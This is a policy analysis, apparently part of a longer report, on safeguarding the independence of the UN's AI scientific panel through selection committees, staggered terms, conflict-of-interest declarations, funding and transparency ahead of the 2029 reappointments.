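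The contrast between Kansas and Australia suggests that a binding list limits governments more than an advisory one. But a list would be hard to make truly binding at the UN, because the General Assembly can replace one resolution with another. A "binding" list would only require governments to change the rules openly before they could appoint someone who wasn't on it.

The reserve list should be short. Four reserves would let the Assembly refuse four names, enough to address a few serious objections but not to remake a panel of forty. The number is a judgement, because the theory explains how each extra name shifts power but not how much power governments ought to have.

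Voting on individuals would have let Ukraine oppose the Russian expert without abstaining on the other 39 people. Ukraine would probably have lost, but other governments would have had to consider its objection separately. But a large group of countries could use all four refusals to reject its sharpest critics. If that happened repeatedly, voting on a slate would be the better rule.

Published reasons for each selection would make such a pattern easier to see. In their February 2025 response to the UN's consultation, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) asked for clear criteria, a public record of the process and a justification for each selection. They also wanted an independent ethics committee to oversee selection and check for conflicts of interest. Their proposal was milder than the May draft, because the committee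 would not necessarily have chosen anyone.

The evidence on openness is mixed. Secrecy weakened Australia's panel but not the EU's Article 255 panel, and openness did little against favouritism in Slovakia. The committee could immediately publish its reasons for choosing each expert and the vote totals, but release individual votes only after the selectors had left the committee. Selectors would eventually have to answer for their votes, but governments could not easily punish them while they were still choosing experts.

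Openness would also answer one of the American complaints about the UN Panel. Besides the dispute over the UN's mandate, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. Better procedures might not change the American vote, but they would make it harder for other governments to share that objection.

### Protecting experts after their appointment

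All forty current terms end on the same day. The zero draft of the rules, reproduced by the technology industry association CCIA with its own edits, would have staggered terms by limiting the first Expert Committee to two years, so that it would not change at the same time as the Advisory Committee. Members of either committee could serve a second three-year term. Dignum and colleagues proposed replacing a quarter or half of the panel every two to four years.

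If panel members served a single four-year term and ten of the forty seats changed each year, a group that captured the selection committee could not appoint a majority of the panel until the third year. To stagger the terms from the start, the forty members appointed in 2029 could draw lots for terms of one, two, three or four years. The selectors could serve single five-year terms, with one from each of the four sources leaving every year.

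There is fair support for limiting members to a single term, mainly from the experience of the WTO and the European Court of Human Rights. However, the panel would lose good members just as they had learned to work together. The evidence for staggering terms is weaker, because staggered terms did not protect America's vaccine advisers from all being dismissed at once.

The evidence is stronger for a rule against dismissal without good cause, and it comes from Lisa Cook's case at the Federal Reserve and from West European regulators. The UN's resolution has no such rule for the Panel, and no court could quickly stop the General Assembly from breaking one. A small group of former international judges could hear cases of serious misconduct or concealed conflicts of interest, but its authority would depend on governments' willingness to respect it. The selection committee should not hear these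 cases, because control over discipline made Slovakia's judicial council so useful to the people who captured it.

Selectors should declare their interests too. A selector might choose a former student, a co-author or an employee of a company that funds their laboratory. Publishing these ties would let others ask the selector to sit out the vote. Evidence that declarations change who gets appointed is hard to find, but they take little effort and are already normal elsewhere. The European Commission, for example, publishes declarations of interest alongside the biographies of the experts on its AI panel. Selectors should also have to wait some years after leaving the committee before they can join the panel.

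Declarations may also be the easiest of these reforms to agree on. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the General Assembly's first session with the Panel's co-chairs, in June. The European Union asked how the Panel handled members' ties to technology companies and national research institutes, and whether members' employers could see its internal discussions. The Group of 77 and China asked how it would avoid conflicts of interest. Their shared concern is encouraging because the two had disagreed about how much influence governments should have.

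### Where the comparison with judges and bankers breaks down

Most judges and central bankers live on the salary from their post. The UN Panel's experts are unpaid and keep their main jobs, although Bengio told governments in June that most attend two or three Panel meetings a week. A rule against dismissal would protect an expert's seat on the Panel, but an annoyed government or company could still threaten the job the expert lives on. Secure terms would therefore probably do less for an AI panel than the evidence from Pakistan and the Federal Reserve suggests.

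Paying members would make them slightly less dependent on their employers and widen the choice of experts. AEI, an American think tank, warns that experts in developing countries may already lack the resources to take part. But a part-time fee would not replace a professor's salary or the computing power a company can offer, and the Panel would have to find the money for it.

Capture is also harder to spot in a panel that writes findings than in a court that gives orders. Researchers could count how often the Pakistani state won its cases, but they cannot easily count the warnings a report should have included but didn't. To influence a panel, a government might only need to get a paragraph softened or a topic moved to next year.

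Because the Panel works by consensus, one member may have more influence over such changes than one vote in forty suggests. Maria Ressa told governments that agreement among so many scientists pushed them towards the centre, and that the preliminary report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from different countries had easily agreed on most issues. This is somewhat reassuring about political influence, but Ressa is a co-chair defending the Panel's work, and members may have agreed easily partly because they left out the most contested claims.

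Selection committees also face a shortage of experts without ties to industry, because too few exist or apply. CCIA considers it essential for the Panel to include company representatives, because so much of the expertise is in the private sector. Morse and colleagues suggest getting that knowledge through a separate industry advisory council, which would meet the Panel's experts at least three times a year. The council could add a footnote to the annual report if all its members agreed, but it would not write the findings. This seems a better starting point than reserving seats for companies, although outsiders questioning a company may learn less than a colleague would.

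Finally, a major power can reject the Panel entirely. Lovelace said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. No voting rule would satisfy a government that objects to any UN role, and such a government can ignore the Panel and support a rival body.

### The case for giving governments more say

Some people would regard this design as a mistake because it protects the experts from the people who are supposed to use their work. A report has an effect only if ministers read it, believe it and commit money or political support to it, and they are more likely to do that if their own officials helped produce it.

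The IPCC is the main example. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, so many officials know the findings well by the end. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another American think tank, recommended that the UN use a similar approach for AI, with deep involvement from member states, because it can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy.

The argument is especially strong for developing countries. They have few leading AI companies and little power over the ones that exist, so the UN is one of the few places where they can influence AI. To them, a committee of academics and UN appointees could look like a way to let people trained in rich countries choose the panel. Even a fair committee might choose a panel that many governments felt no connection to.

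Governments without a say in appointments may also seek influence in more damaging ways, such as cutting the Panel's funding, rewriting its mandate or setting up bodies that they control. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July with 29 members led by China. The organization promotes cooperation and does not assess evidence, but it shows how quickly countries can create an alternative. If governments abandoned the Panel because they were excluded from appointments, the safeguard would have failed even if every expert was independent.

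These are serious objections, and the evidence does not settle them. The IPCC has been influential, but it also has strong science, decades of practice and a climate treaty that uses its work, so nobody can say how much of its influence comes from governments' involvement. No study shows that a more independent panel would persuade more governments, either. There is fairly good evidence that politicians use appointments to get decisions they like, but hardly any on whether independently chosen scientists change politicians' minds.

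The risk to a panel's independence depends largely on what governments can influence. Letting them choose the questions makes a report more useful to them, and it is hard to see how a panel could be relevant without hearing what they need. In June, the European Union gave the co-chairs a list of topics for future briefs, including children, jobs and cybersecurity, without asking for control over the answers. Letting governments choose the experts is riskier, and letting them edit the findings is riskier still. The reworked committee gives governments a quarter of the selectors and up to four refusals, and they could also have a formal right to propose topics.

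If that were not enough to keep most governments interested, giving them more selectors would be better than letting them approve the text. Selectors make their choices before anyone knows exactly what the report will conclude, while a government editing a finished report can target the sentence it dislikes. This concession should have a limit too, because attention from governments does little good if they listen only to experts who agree with them.

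### Safeguards that don't depend on appointments

Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's preliminary report relied heavily on AI developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though the Panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. A selection committee would not address this problem, because even forty fully independent experts would face it if companies had most of the data. Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, ranks topics and decides when members disagree, along with summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside experts.

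The Panel can adopt open methods without permission from governments, and doing so would help even with its current members. Open methods also make quiet interference harder, since anyone who wanted to remove a finding would have to give a reason consistent with the published rules. They are less useful if nearly all the members share the same assumptions, because nobody may think to question them. Choosing a varied group is a better remedy for that.

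Recording dissent would help address the weakness of consensus that Ressa described. Morse and colleagues suggest that reports should include every credible position, which would also show readers how uncertain the experts are. But named dissent could expose members to pressure from governments or employers, as it seems to have done at the WTO. The Panel could instead describe a minority view and state how many members hold it without naming them. Readers would learn, for example, that eight of forty experts wanted a stronger warning, though they could not check whether those eight had conflicts of interest.

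Governments can also influence a panel through its funding, a risk that pooled contributions are meant to reduce. Dignum and colleagues preferred a fixed annual budget from the UN, or small contributions from many countries if that was impossible. At the June briefing, Bengio said how valuable the Panel members' April retreat in Madrid had been, then had to ask the governments he was reporting to for help with the cost of meeting in person. There is no sign that this affected the report, but experts who need governments to fund next year's travel have a reason to avoid offending them. Even with pooled funding, governments could still cut their contributions together.

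Several panels are harder to capture than one, and readers can compare their conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment argued that no single effort could be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous at once, so several should complement each other. Having several panels protects against capture only if their members and funders differ, so overlapping roles like Bengio's weaken the protection. Companies can also supply some of a new body's members. Common Dreams reported in July that the International Telecommunication Union was convening a commission on AI co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, with Amazon's chief executive among its members. Salesforce also employs a member of the UN Panel. The commission may do useful work, but if it agreed with the Panel on a finding that mattered to Salesforce, the agreement would be weak evidence that the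 finding was right.

Publishing the Panel's methods and its members' interests seems the best immediate step, because the Panel and the UN could start doing so before the next appointments. But this would be a poor substitute for a selection committee if a future Secretary-General started filling seats with friends of governments. Disclosure would do little to prevent those appointments, although it might let readers see clearly how a badly chosen panel had reached its conclusions.

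### When the rules could change

A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and could set up a selection committee without waiting for the General Assembly. The resolution does not specify who must screen applications, so a committee could replace the three UN bodies that did so last time. But a later Secretary-General could abolish the committee just as easily, and the Assembly would not have to accept its list.

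Governments would have to agree to give the committee a firmer legal basis or to change the length of terms. Their next opportunity is the review of the Global Digital Compact. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will lead the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and hold talks among governments on priorities for AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the results will feed into the review, scheduled for September 2027.

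The review might not discuss appointments, because the Assembly does not have to reopen the Panel's terms of reference. Schoemaker explains that co-facilitators appointed by the Assembly's president will manage the process and could limit it to taking stock of the compact's existing commitments. Schoemaker's five suggestions for the review concern matters such as data and support for poorer delegations, and none is about how the UN chooses the Panel's experts. No government seems to have publicly proposed reviving the committee.

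Reopening the rules also has risks. Governments that want more control could use the negotiation to demand the power to approve the Panel's reports, and others could try to end the Panel. Supporters of a selection committee might reasonably prefer to have the Secretary-General set one up first, then ask the Assembly to make it permanent after it has produced a good list of candidates.

The current members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The UN would need several months for another open call and vote, and a new selection committee would also need time to recruit its own members. The committee would probably have to exist by the middle of 2028 to choose the next panel. Otherwise the UN is likely to use the 2025 method again, and the same forty people could apply.
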